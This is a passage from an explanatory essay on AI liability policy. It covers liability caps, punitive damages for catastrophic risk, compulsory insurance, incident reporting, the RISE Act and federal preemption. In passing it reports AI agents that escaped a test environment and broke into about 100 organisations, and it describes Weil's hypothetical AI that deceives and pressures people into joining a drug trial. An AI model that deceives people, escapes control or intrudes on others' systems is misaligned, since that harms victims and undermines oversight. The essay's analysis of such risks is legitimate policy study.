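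### Should the law cancel these clauses?

The law already cancels some liability caps. In California, a company cannot use a contract to escape responsibility for fraud or deliberate injury, courts usually refuse to enforce a waiver of liability for gross negligence, and a manufacturer cannot make injured consumers give up product liability claims. The caps therefore matter most for financial losses caused by ordinary carelessness.

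There is a reasonable case for capping liability for such losses. In *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854), an English court held that a carrier who delayed a mill's broken crankshaft did not owe the miller his lost profits, because the carrier had no reason to know that the mill would stand idle. Chatbot subscribers also differ in how much they could lose. Suppose an error could cost 99 of every 100 subscribers at most $100, but could cost the other, who uses the chatbot to run a business, $50,000. If an error hits one subscriber in 100 each year, full liability would cost the developer up to about $6 per subscriber a year, $5 of it for the business user's losses. A cap gives the business user a reason to check the output or buy insurance, and the other subscribers pay less.

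That argument assumes customers understand the risk and could refuse it. A bank that spends millions on AI can negotiate its own terms, but someone who clicks "I agree" cannot.

The AI LEAD Act, which Durbin and Hawley introduced, would make clauses in developers' terms unenforceable if they waive a right, rule out a court or procedure, or "unreasonably" limit liability for harm the act covers. The ban would protect deployers as well as consumers. It would probably end compulsory arbitration and bans on class actions in cases under the act. Only Congress can do that, because the Supreme Court held in 2011 that the Federal Arbitration Act overrides state rules against class-action waivers. The word "unreasonably" would still allow some caps, so courts would have to decide, for example, whether $240 is a reasonable limit on a $50,000 loss.

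The act is less clear about indemnities. A developer could pay a victim in full and then recover the money from the deployer, and a court might decide that this does not limit anyone's liability. The draft Trump America AI Act, which Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026, contains a similar ban. According to Barnes & Thornburg, it would also make developers and deployers jointly liable when both contributed to the harm.

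### Proving a case when the defendant has the records

Hugging Face could reconstruct the attack because the agents left traces on its own machines. But a negligence claim would depend on alerts, warnings and decisions inside OpenAI. In an American court, a victim can usually demand records of these only after filing a suit, and the complaint has to contain enough facts to survive an early attempt to dismiss it. For four months, RubyGems could not even have named a defendant.

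If companies had a duty to notify victims, victims would know whom to ask for records, but they would still have to get them. On 9 October 2026 the federal government's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, declared that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy the harm. Eastland reports that the statement followed a disclosure by Anthropic and threatened consequences without specifying them.

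Courts can punish a company that destroys evidence. Under the federal rules, however, a judge can tell a jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the company meant to keep them from the other side. A company that never logged its AI agents' actions has destroyed nothing, so a duty to disclose does little good without a duty to keep logs.

Another remedy is to let the court presume what the victim cannot prove. Europe's new directive does this when a maker withholds evidence. The AI LEAD Act would let a court infer a defect without proof of exactly what went wrong, if the incident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and did not result solely from something else. Such presumptions also give companies a reason to keep logs, which are the best way to rebut them. But a careful small deployer with poor records may pay for harm it did not cause.

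Presumptions work less well when there are several possible culprits. Suppose 1,000 companies suffer similar break-ins that cost them $10,000 each. A developer's agents caused 400 and criminals caused the other 600, but nobody can tell which are which. Victims in civil cases have to show that their account is more likely than not to be true. Each can show only a 40 per cent chance that the developer's agents were responsible, so they all lose, and the developer pays nothing for $4 million of harm. If its agents had caused 600 of the break-ins, all 1,000 victims could win, and the developer would pay $10 million for $6 million of harm.

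A court could avoid both errors by awarding each victim 40 per cent of the loss, or $4,000, so that the developer pays exactly the $4 million in losses its agents caused. California's supreme court did something similar in 1980, in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*. Women whose mothers had taken the drug DES could not tell which company had made it, so the court let them recover from the manufacturers according to their market shares. In the AI case the court would need to know the 40 per cent figure, which again depends on the developer disclosing what its agents did.

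Human decisions also make causation harder to prove. If the litigant in the Nippon Life case would have filed 10 of the 44 motions without ChatGPT, then ChatGPT accounts for the other 34, or about $230,000 of the insurer's costs. The saved conversations might show whether the litigant already meant to fight on or had accepted the settlement until the chatbot cast doubt on it. Even with that evidence, a court would still have to decide whether OpenAI should be liable for an adult's free choice.

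### Losses too small to sue over

Suppose an AI shopping agent wrongly charges 100,000 customers $80 each. The developer or the shop has taken $8 million, but nobody will pay a lawyer to recover $80. A class action, in which a few people sue for everyone in the same position, makes the case worth bringing. If the lawyers take a quarter of the award, each customer gets $60. The company still pays the full $8 million, and that total affects its next decision.

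OpenAI's consumer terms rule out class actions. A customer may go to a small claims court or to arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the case. Lawyers have responded to such clauses by filing thousands of arbitration demands at once. In 2020 Judge William Alsup ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate more than 5,000 couriers' claims, with fees of about $9.5 million. OpenAI's terms limit such fees. If 25 or more customers with the same lawyers file similar claims within 90 days, the arbitration service hears them in batches of up to 50 and charges one set of fees for each batch. The 100,000 shoppers would need at least 2,000 batches.

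Third parties have signed no such waiver, but an American court allows a class action for damages only if the questions the members share outweigh the ones that differ. People who all installed the same malicious package might qualify, but the 100 or so organisations that OpenAI notified in 2026 might not, because its agents reached them in different ways and for different reasons. State attorneys general need no class and never accepted the terms, so they can sue where customers cannot, though they take on few cases.

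### The judgment-proof problem

In 1986, Shavell analysed what happens when an injurer could owe more than it owns. Suppose an AI developer faces a 1 per cent chance of an accident that would do $10 billion of damage, so the expected harm is $100 million. A $60 million precaution would cut the chance to 0.2 per cent and the expected harm to $20 million. The precaution is worth taking because the $80 million reduction in expected harm is more than it costs.

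If the developer has only $2 billion, it can lose no more than that. It expects to pay $20 million in damages without the precaution and $4 million with it. The precaution saves the developer $16 million but costs $60 million, so the developer won't take it. A larger judgment would not change this decision, because the developer would already be bankrupt.

How much the precaution saves the developer also depends on the liability rule. It saves 0.8 per cent of the developer's assets under strict liability, but the full 1 per cent under negligence, because a careful developer then owes nothing.

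| Developer's assets | Saving under strict liability | Takes the precaution? | Saving under negligence | Takes the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2bn | $16m | No | $20m | No |
| $7bn | $56m | No | $70m | Yes |
| $8bn | $64m | Yes | $80m | Yes |
| $10bn | $80m | Yes | $100m | Yes |

The developer needs $7.5 billion to act under strict liability and $6 billion under negligence. This lower threshold is an advantage of negligence, but it depends on a court being able to tell afterwards that the precaution was missing, and victims still bear the remaining $20 million of expected harm.

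A company's total assets overstate what victims can collect. Lenders with security over its data centres get paid first, and victims share what is left with unpaid suppliers. A large company can also put a risky product into a subsidiary with little money of its own, and courts rarely make the parent pay.

However, a developer that investors value at hundreds of billions of dollars could sell new shares to pay a $10 billion judgment, and would do so to keep its future profits. The problem is therefore worst for small developers, for deployers and users, and for accidents large enough to ruin even the biggest firms. Lawmakers can extend liability to someone with more money, as the AI LEAD Act would by making a deployer liable in place of an insolvent developer. They can also require every firm to hold a minimum amount of capital or insurance before it takes the risk.

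### Punitive damages for disasters that have not happened

Courts could not collect the damages for a million deaths, or award any after human extinction. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in such catastrophes. It proposes making a developer pay for the risk of catastrophe when the same kind of failure causes a smaller harm that a court can deal with.

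In Filan's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil gives the example of an AI system running a trial of a risky drug. The system cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining, and a few hundred of them fall ill. The victims can sue for their injuries, but the people who released the system could not have been sure that it would fail in such a limited way.

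Suppose an AI system causes $50 million in injuries, and the court finds that releasing it also carried a one in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. At $10 million a life, roughly the figure American regulators use, that risk has an expected cost of $1 billion. If the chance of a smaller incident that victims could sue over was one in 10, the court would have to add $10 billion to the award, because the developer would have expected to face it only one time in 10. A developer that foresaw this would count the full $1 billion when deciding whether to release the system, and ideally no court would ever have to make the award.

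American courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which is harder to prove than negligence. The Supreme Court has also said that few punitive awards more than nine times the victim's loss will be constitutional, and here the ratio would be 200 to one. Weil told Filan that courts are unlikely to change these rules themselves and that legislatures are more likely to.

The size of the award also depends on a probability that experts dispute. If the jury believed that the chance of a million deaths was one in a million, the punitive award would fall from $10 billion to $100 million. Weil answers that juries need not be accurate as long as they don't err systematically in one direction, because developers respond to the average award they expect. That is true of a developer that faces many cases, but one that expects a single case, with a bill somewhere between $100 million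 and $10 billion, might leave the business or decide that the number is too speculative to plan for.

A more serious objection is that firms would learn to avoid the small cases without reducing the large risk. The developer in Weil's example might have a person approve every message to volunteers. That would stop the deception of patients and the lawsuits, but the system would be as likely as before to deceive people in other tasks.

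Weil acknowledges this danger and would have courts base punitive damages on how far the measures that prevent the small harm would also have made the catastrophe less likely. If a cheap patch could stop deception in drug trials and nowhere else, the developer would owe deceived patients little in punitive damages and so would gain little from the patch. Large awards would apply to failures that only a more trustworthy system could avoid.

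This is a good answer in principle, but a jury would have to decide what would have repaired a system that its own developers do not fully understand. It also fails for any system capable enough to avoid detectable small failures before a large one. Weil concedes that other policies are needed where small failures give no warning of a catastrophe.

The judgment-proof problem also limits punitive damages. A developer with $2 billion can pay at most $2 billion, so the threat of owing $10.05 billion will not make it much more careful than the threat of owing $50 million plus a fine it could afford. Weil therefore combines the proposal with compulsory insurance. But California, where many AI developers are based, does not let insurers pay punitive damages, so its legislature would have to change that rule too.

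### Insurers step back

Many businesses assume that their ordinary liability insurance would pay if their AI harmed someone. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reports that AI exclusions are spreading through general liability policies, which cover injuries and property damage, and professional liability policies, which cover bad work or advice. Most customers have not checked their policies. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

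An exclusion for every loss "arising out of" AI can be very broad. If an employee uses a chatbot to draft an advertisement, rewrites half of it and libels a competitor, the insurer can argue that the claim arose out of AI, while the business can argue that it arose out of the rewriting. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over how far the new exclusions extend. A business that knew it had lost its cover might use AI more cautiously, but one that has not noticed will carry on as before, and its victims will have less money to claim.

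Insurers have good reason to hesitate to cover AI failures. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, about 100 businesses will claim, and the insurer can be fairly confident of paying between $80 million and $120 million. If the businesses all rely on the same AI model and lose money only when a fault in it hits them all at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average cost is $100 million a year in both cases, but in the second the insurer needs $10 billion in reserve.

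The agent incidents of 2026 also raised questions about whether an autonomous AI system counts as an attacker under cyber insurance policies and who is liable for what it does. *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026), a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg in August, describes insurers working through both. The answers matter to a victim such as Hugging Face because cyber policies typically describe an intruder as a person or a criminal group, and an AI agent is neither. Clear wording would also help victims because an insurer that pays a claim can usually take over the customer's right to sue. One insurer might then gather dozens of claims against a developer that victims would not pursue individually. Many policies, though, have a deductible (the part of a loss the customer bears first) above the $4,000 that a typical check of a company's systems might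 cost.

In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Allen (2026) argues that insurance can speed up the use of AI and proposes four policy interventions to build a stronger insurance market. A deployer that can buy cover will adopt tools it would otherwise avoid. That is welcome if the premium reflects the tool's danger. If governments hold premiums down, the public takes on part of the risk.

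### Whether cover restores the incentive or dulls it

The judgment-proof developer with $2 billion would not buy full insurance voluntarily. A fair premium for a 1 per cent chance of a $10 billion loss is $100 million a year, but without a policy the developer expects to lose only $20 million a year, which is 1 per cent of its $2 billion. Firms with too little money to pay for the harm they might cause therefore have the least reason to insure against it, unless the law requires them to.

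Suppose the law does require full cover. If the insurer charges $100 million whatever the developer does, the developer has no reason to spend $60 million on the precaution. Insurance has then made matters slightly worse by removing even the $16 million incentive. If the insurer checks for the precaution and cuts the premium to $20 million, the developer saves $80 million and so takes the precaution. A smaller discount may not be enough, because the premium has to fall by at least $60 million, three-quarters of the true reduction in risk, to cover the precaution's cost.

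So the answer depends on whether insurers can tell a safe developer from a dangerous one. Insurers have done this in other industries. From the 1860s, the Hartford Steam Boiler company inspected the boilers it insured, which gave factory owners a reason to maintain them. But boilers failed often enough for inspectors to learn why. There are no records of $10 billion AI accidents to learn from, and a new model may behave differently from the last one. An insurer could still use indirect evidence, such as whether a developer disconnects its hacking tests from the internet or how quickly it notices that an agent has escaped.

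Under Weil's version of compulsory insurance, the cover required would increase with a model's capabilities. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a model could cause and require that much cover, and the developer could release the model if it found an insurer whose price it could afford. The release decision would then depend partly on an insurer, which has no stake in winning the race to release. The requirement would also restrain developers whose managers sincerely believe the danger is negligible and so aren't deterred by the threat of lawsuits.

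The required insurance cover has to be large to work. A developer with $2 billion of its own needs another $5.5 billion of cover before taking the precaution saves it money. Weil told Filan that insurance policies currently tend to max out at about $10 billion, enough to cover roughly 1,000 deaths at the regulators' figure. Harms above what the market would insure would count toward punitive damages, and a developer could raise that limit by finding a bigger policy.

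Compulsory cover has drawbacks. Insurers that lack data charge higher premiums, which a rich developer can afford but a university laboratory may not. Developers who give their models away would struggle to buy cover for everything that strangers might do with them. A developer could also set up its own insurance company, as many large firms do, and so satisfy the rule without any outsider examining its work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that insurers have real potential to make frontier AI safer, but recommends that any mandate concentrate on catastrophes and exclude insurers owned by the developers they cover.

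### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power posed the same problem in the 1950s. American insurers would offer only about $60 million of cover for each plant, and companies would not build reactors with unlimited liability above that. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited what they could owe. Today the operator of a large reactor site must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country pays up to about $166 million for each reactor it runs. These payments could total roughly $16 billion, and operators owe nothing beyond that unless Congress decides otherwise.

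The cap on nuclear operators' liability is a subsidy. If an accident did $100 billion of damage, victims or taxpayers would bear about $84 billion, and no operator takes that part into account. But removing the cap would not by itself make operators pay. Japan put no limit on its operators' liability and required them to carry 120 billion yen of cover. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima disaster has passed 10 trillion yen, more than 80 times the required cover, and a government-backed fund has had to advance the money.

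The pooled fund is the more useful part of the precedent for AI. Suppose five developers, each with $2 billion, agree to share the cost of a $10 billion accident at any one of them. The developer that could take the $60 million precaution still saves only $16 million by taking it. But the precaution also saves the other four a total of $64 million, so they could pay its full cost and still save $4 million. Members of such a fund therefore have good reason to find out how careful each of them is. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and their mutual insurer has used its ratings in setting premiums.

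AI developers would find this harder. Most nuclear operators of that time were regional monopolies, so they lost nothing by showing their control rooms to engineers from other utilities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers, and an inspector would need to see the details they least want rivals to learn. An independent inspector bound to secrecy could avoid that problem, but the developers would have to agree on who appoints the inspector and what happens to a member that fails.

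## Lawsuits, rules or lighter burdens: how much should AI firms bear?

Compulsory insurance and shared funds make firms more likely to be able to pay for the harm they cause. They don't settle how much of that harm firms should pay for, or whether the prospect of paying is enough to make them careful. In the autumn of 2026, some American officials and investors wanted lawsuits instead of new AI safety rules, while many researchers wanted both. Others wanted the law to shield AI firms from part of the burden, arguing that AI's benefits far exceed what its makers earn from it.

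### Lawsuits instead of new rules

On 15 September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told a House committee that the best way to guarantee safety was to make AI's creators "liable for what they build and generate" (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). He later told CNBC that the government would not be a "liability shield" for the companies and that they could slow down whenever they wanted (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, also argues that existing liability law would work better than new rules. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quotes him as saying that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

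The argument has strengths. A regulator must write one rule for many companies before anyone knows what will go wrong, while a company that expects to pay for harm can choose the precautions that suit its own system. Damages also go to victims, unlike fines. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) points out that every person is capable of crime, yet the law punishes criminal acts rather than locking everyone up in advance.

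Supporters also distrust regulators. At a Senate hearing in 2023, Josh Hawley said that agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they oversee. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir and an investor in Anthropic, warns that the rules Anthropic and OpenAI favour could produce an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control*. If complying with a new law cost $20 million a year, that would be about 0.03 per cent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but a fifth of the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million. Under a liability rule, the start-up would pay damages only if it harmed someone.

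Liability can also change companies' decisions without a trial. In *The Real AI Fear*, Kessler (2026) cites BMW and Mercedes, which won German approval in 2024 for cars that let the driver look away from the road. Both paused the feature this year, citing costs. Kessler suspects the real reason is that a court would blame the carmaker for a crash in such a car, but the driver for a crash in an ordinary one. If so, liability made the companies more cautious than the regulator required. It may also have kept a safer car off the road, since nobody has shown which kind crashes more often.

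The weakness of this position is that existing law often makes nobody pay. Courts usually refuse to compensate strangers for purely financial losses, and Stanciuc notes that the main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts on its own. Someone who wants creators to pay for the harm their systems cause should therefore support a new liability law, such as Trahan's CLAIM draft. President Trump has suggested that the Justice Department could step in if models get out of hand, as Eastland reports, but the same gaps would limit its cases.

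Bessent also treated a request for an antitrust waiver and a request for limits on liability as the same thing. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver so that companies could hold certain safety conversations while working on voluntary standards. Hawley called this an antitrust exemption, which is fair because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on. Such a waiver would not reduce any victim's claim. However, OpenAI had backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm from AI, so Bessent's suspicion had some basis. He is right that any company can slow down, but one that does so alone loses customers to its rivals, much like the firm that holds back from automating in *The AI Layoff Trap*.

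In practice, the White House has gone beyond lawsuits. In late September, Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and to meet January deadlines for control standards and board reviews (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord is not binding (Political Wire 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*).

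### When lawsuits need rules beside them

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, agrees that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause, but thinks it "simply doesn't follow" that rules are unnecessary. In *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy* (2026), he points to aviation, which has both rules and liability. Karen Kornbluh, a former director of the US National AI Office, adds that cars, drugs and financial services also have government standards, compliance checks, incident investigations and liability.

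Marcus had made the same case at the 2023 hearing, when Hawley asked why Congress should not just let people sue. Marcus replied that a lawsuit can take a decade or more and that existing law has gaps. Hawley asked whether lawsuits would be slower than Congress. More than three years later, Congress has passed neither a general liability law for AI nor binding safety rules for frontier models, though Hawley now supports both.

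The economist Steven Shavell gave this debate its standard form in a 1984 article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*. Lawsuits work better when the firm knows more about the risk than a regulator does. Rules work better when the firm could not pay for the harm or when victims are unlikely to sue. Cost usually favours lawsuits, because courts spend money only after something goes wrong, while inspectors have to check everyone. AI scores differently on these points depending on the harm:

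| Question | A user injured by a chatbot | Agents that break into 100 organisations | A catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows the risk best? | Developer, which favours lawsuits | Developer, which favours lawsuits | Nobody knows enough |
| Can the developer pay? | Usually, which favours lawsuits | A large one can, which favours lawsuits | No, which favours rules |
| Will victims sue? | Often, which favours lawsuits | Seldom, which favours rules | Too late to matter, which favours rules |
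| Which costs less to run? | Lawsuits | Lawsuits, if victims can join together | Rules, since there are few frontier developers to inspect |

Lawsuits therefore work fairly well for the chatbot cases, while the argument for rules is strongest for catastrophes. The break-ins of 2026 fall in between, because OpenAI knew the risk and could have paid damages, but most of its victims lost too little to sue and some did not know whom to blame.

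An example shows how much depends on the chance of a lawsuit. Suppose two developers can each take a $6 million precaution that prevents all the harm their systems would do. One system would do $20 million of harm and the other $4 million, and a regulator cannot tell which is which. The precaution is worth taking only for the more dangerous system.

| Arrangement | Dangerous system | Safer system | Total cost to everyone |
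|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits, and victims recover a quarter of their losses | Skips the precaution | Skips it | $24m |
| A rule requires the precaution | Takes it | Takes it | $12m |
| Lawsuits plus a duty to report incidents, and victims recover half | Takes it | Skips it | $11m |

With lawsuits alone, the dangerous system's developer expects to pay only $5 million, so it skips the $6 million precaution. A rule requiring the precaution fixes that but wastes $6 million on a system that would have done only $4 million of harm. The cheapest arrangement requires each developer to spend $0.5 million on logs and incident reports, which in this example doubles the share of losses that victims recover. The dangerous system's developer then expects to pay $10 million if it skips the precaution, so it takes it.

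The result depends on the share that victims recover. If reporting raised that share from 25 to only 28 per cent, the dangerous system's developer would still skip the precaution, and the direct rule would be better. Shavell concluded that societies should often use both lawsuits and safety rules, with the rules less strict than they would need to be if nobody could sue.

### How reports and audits help victims sue

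Incident reports and audits could uncover company records that victims often lack. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June 2026. According to Roll Call, it would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery and imminent risks within 24 hours. OpenAI took 30 days to tell Australia about the Medicare intrusion, so the 15-day deadline would have halved the delay if the intrusion had counted as a critical safety incident under the draft.

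California already has such a duty under SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, usually within 15 days. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, although some cases in which a model deceives its developer also count. The law does not require companies to tell the victims. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, that California's choices in applying the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

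An audit can show what a company knew. If an auditor warns that a test environment has an open route to the internet and the company carries on, a victim can use the warning to prove carelessness or even recklessness. A clean audit helps the company, but American courts usually treat compliance with a rule as evidence of care, not a complete defence. The Obernolte-Trahan draft would require twice-yearly checks by private verifiers. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would license the verifiers and receive the results. NetChoice, the technology trade group, objects that these audits could expose trade secrets. Verifiers may also hesitate to upset the companies that choose and pay them.

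Using safety reports in court can also make people less candid. American aviation law addresses this by letting crash victims use the National Transportation Safety Board's factual findings in court, but not its conclusions about the probable cause. A similar rule for AI would give a victim such as RubyGems the timeline and the logs, while still letting engineers speak freely to investigators about why an agent escaped.

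### What fines under the EU AI Act add

Reporting an incident exposes a company to claims, so the company needs a reason to report. Suppose reporting would lead to $10 million in claims, and regulators discover one hidden incident in ten. A company that hides an incident then has a one-in-ten chance of paying both the claims and a fine. On average, hiding costs less than reporting unless the fine is at least $90 million. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is far too small to deter hiding in this example. The Obernolte-Trahan draft's penalty of up to $1 million a day could reach $90 million in three months.

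The European Union's AI Act allows much higher fines. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many kinds of task, up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with €60 billion in turnover, the maximum is €1.8 billion. The Commission does not have to prove that a breach harmed anyone, so it can fine careless conduct that victims would never sue over. A large company can also pay such a fine, whereas it could not pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

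For the most powerful models, the Act also requires providers to track and report serious incidents without undue delay. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that this duty depends on how regulators interpret one definition, and that companies may be underreporting because its scope is unclear. The definition covers death, serious damage to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure, among other harms. It is hard to see how it would cover a week of staff time spent checking servers. The Act also exempts testing before a model reaches the market, so it is poorly suited to the attack on Hugging Face.

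### The RISE Act's bargain

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed a partial shield in June 2025. Her RISE Act, U.S. Senate's *S. 2081* (2025), would protect a developer from civil liability for errors its product makes when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish a model card, which describes the model's training data, tests and limits, and a model specification, which sets out how the developer wants the model to behave. It would also have to tell professionals about known failures. The shield would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct.

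The bargain is partly sensible. A doctor can check an AI's suggestion against the patient in the room, so on Calabresi's test the doctor may be able to avoid a mistake at lower cost than the developer. Similarly, under American drug law, a manufacturer usually meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor. The public would also learn a good deal that developers now keep to themselves about their models.

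Drug makers remain liable for careless design, but the RISE Act would excuse it for AI developers. Suppose a developer carelessly releases a faulty model, an accountant relies on it, and the client loses $2 million. If the accountant has $1 million of insurance and few other assets, the client bears the other $1 million and the developer pays nothing. The developer would also have 30 days to disclose a newly discovered failure before losing its immunity. A client who suffered a loss on the twentieth day could hold the developer liable only by proving recklessness.

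As worded, the shield would also cover claims by people who were not clients. If an engineer used AI to design a footbridge and an error made the bridge collapse, an injured pedestrian could sue the engineer but could not sue the AI's developer for mere carelessness. The act would not have helped OpenAI in 2026, because no professional was serving a client when its agents entered other people's systems. The act would not have blocked the Garcia and Raine suits either.

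### Overriding state laws

Others would protect firms from state laws. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wants a federal moratorium on state AI laws, and Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, has defended the idea. According to the Institute for Law & AI, which disagrees, Frazier thinks differing state liability rules would hurt small developers most, and that judges lack the expertise to apply liability consistently while norms for AI are still forming.

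Another argument for a single national rule is that state laws can also create externalities. When a state sets a strict standard for a product sold everywhere, its residents get the extra safety, but customers and shareholders in other states bear much of the cost. The state's legislators have little reason to consider that cost.

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, counters that the Obernolte-Trahan draft would turn the states' minimum protections into a federal maximum. For three years, the draft would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not laws on their use. Ordinary negligence law would probably survive because it applies to everyone, but a state law that made only AI developers strictly liable might not. Overriding state law is easiest to defend when Congress replaces it with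 something at least as protective. The Senate took a similar view in July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws that offered little in their place.

Anthropic has proposed its own federal bill. Safety advocates criticized a draft that Politico published in October 2026. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

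### The libertarian case against special liability

Jack Solowey, an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposed a Senate bill that would have made AI providers liable for investors' losses when their customers broke securities law. A private fraud claim normally requires proof that the defendant intended to deceive. The bill would have treated the provider as having its customer's state of mind, according to The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations* (2024). If a manager used a chatbot to polish a false statement to shareholders, the chatbot's maker could have owed damages even if it did not know about the lie.

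This is a good objection to that bill, because the manager knew the statement was false and could have avoided the loss without spending anything. It applies less to an agent that breaks into a stranger's computer without being asked, because the developer is usually the one who could have prevented that loss.

Daniel Lyons argues in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* (2025) that special penalties for using AI discourage people from adopting it even where it is safer than the alternative, and favour large companies over start-ups and charities. A hospital might keep a less accurate human procedure because a mistake by the AI would cost it more in court. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, cites the lawyer Peter Huber's description of American liability law as a "litigation tax" that delays better products. Lyons's argument supports applying the same liability rules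 to AI and people, but not granting AI immunity, which would give it an advantage over human professionals who remain liable.

### The benefits that innovators do not capture

The best argument for a lighter burden is that innovation also has positive externalities. If firms do not collect the full benefit of what they invent, charging them for all the harm leaves them with the full costs but only part of the gains. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2.2 per cent of the total value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001, with most of the rest going to consumers. Generative AI seems to follow the same pattern. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson put its value to American users at $97 billion in 2024, while the main providers took in roughly $7 billion from those users.

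Suppose an AI product is worth $1 billion to society after production costs, and its developer keeps 2.2 per cent, or $22 million. The product does $50 million of harm to outsiders. A $10 million precaution would reduce the harm to $20 million. If the developer cannot raise its price, the rules produce these results:

| Rule | Takes the precaution | Releases the product | Net gain to everyone | Outsiders' unpaid loss |
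|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity | No | Yes | $950m | $50m |
| Negligence | Yes | Yes | $970m | $20m |
| Strict liability | No product to protect | No | 0 | 0 |
| Strict liability and a $10m subsidy | Yes | Yes | $970m | 0 |

Under strict liability, the developer would pay $30 million for the precaution and the remaining harm, more than the $22 million it earns, so society would lose a product worth nearly $1 billion. Negligence is a better way to avoid this serious loss than immunity. It would keep the product on the market and still lead the developer to take the precaution, because a careful developer owes nothing for the harm that remains. A subsidy would do the same and also compensate the victims. The argument from uncaptured benefits therefore supports either negligence or a subsidy, but doesn't justify excusing carelessness.

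Immunity is also a badly aimed subsidy, since it is worth $50 million to a developer whose product does $50 million of harm and nothing to one whose product does none. A government that wants more AI can instead pay for research, computing power or access for schools and hospitals, without giving more to developers whose products do more harm. Officials may choose badly, and a subsidy needs a budget every year while immunity appears free. But immunity also has a cost, which the people who are hurt bear.

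The premise may also fail when the people who benefit are paying customers, because their payments can help cover damages. If every competing developer owes the same damages, prices rise, and customers who together gain $978 million can afford another $30 million. The argument is stronger where nobody can charge the people who benefit, as with free models, security fixes that protect everyone, or a product whose users would leave if it stopped being free. It is also stronger where foreign rivals sell into the same market and can ignore American judgments.

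Nordhaus's figure is an average across the whole economy, so it does not measure how much one more AI model adds. If a rival's model is nearly as good, another may add little, even though AI as a whole is worth a great deal. Companies may even invest too much, because some of each one's gains come from taking business from the others. Anthropic's $895 billion in spending commitments do not suggest that low rewards are holding frontier developers back.

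US vaccine law shows how legislators can shield firms from lawsuits and still compensate victims. In the 1980s lawsuits drove several manufacturers out of the American market, and in 1986 Congress limited suits against those that remained and created a fund to compensate injured children. A tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents now pays for the fund. The tax doesn't vary with a manufacturer's safety record, so it gives them little reason to take care, and drug regulators have to make sure they do. A similar arrangement for AI would need both a fund and a regulator, and the RISE Act provides neither.

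### Charging for harm and forbidding the activity

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and other non-profits went much further on 12 November 2026, when they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal, the suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

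Every rule so far in this section lets a firm carry on if it takes care or pays. In 1972 Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished two kinds of rule. One lets someone cause harm at a price a court sets, and the other requires the consent of the people at risk. The non-profits' order would be closer to the second kind, but the companies could not realistically buy consent from millions of people, so the order would work as a ban.

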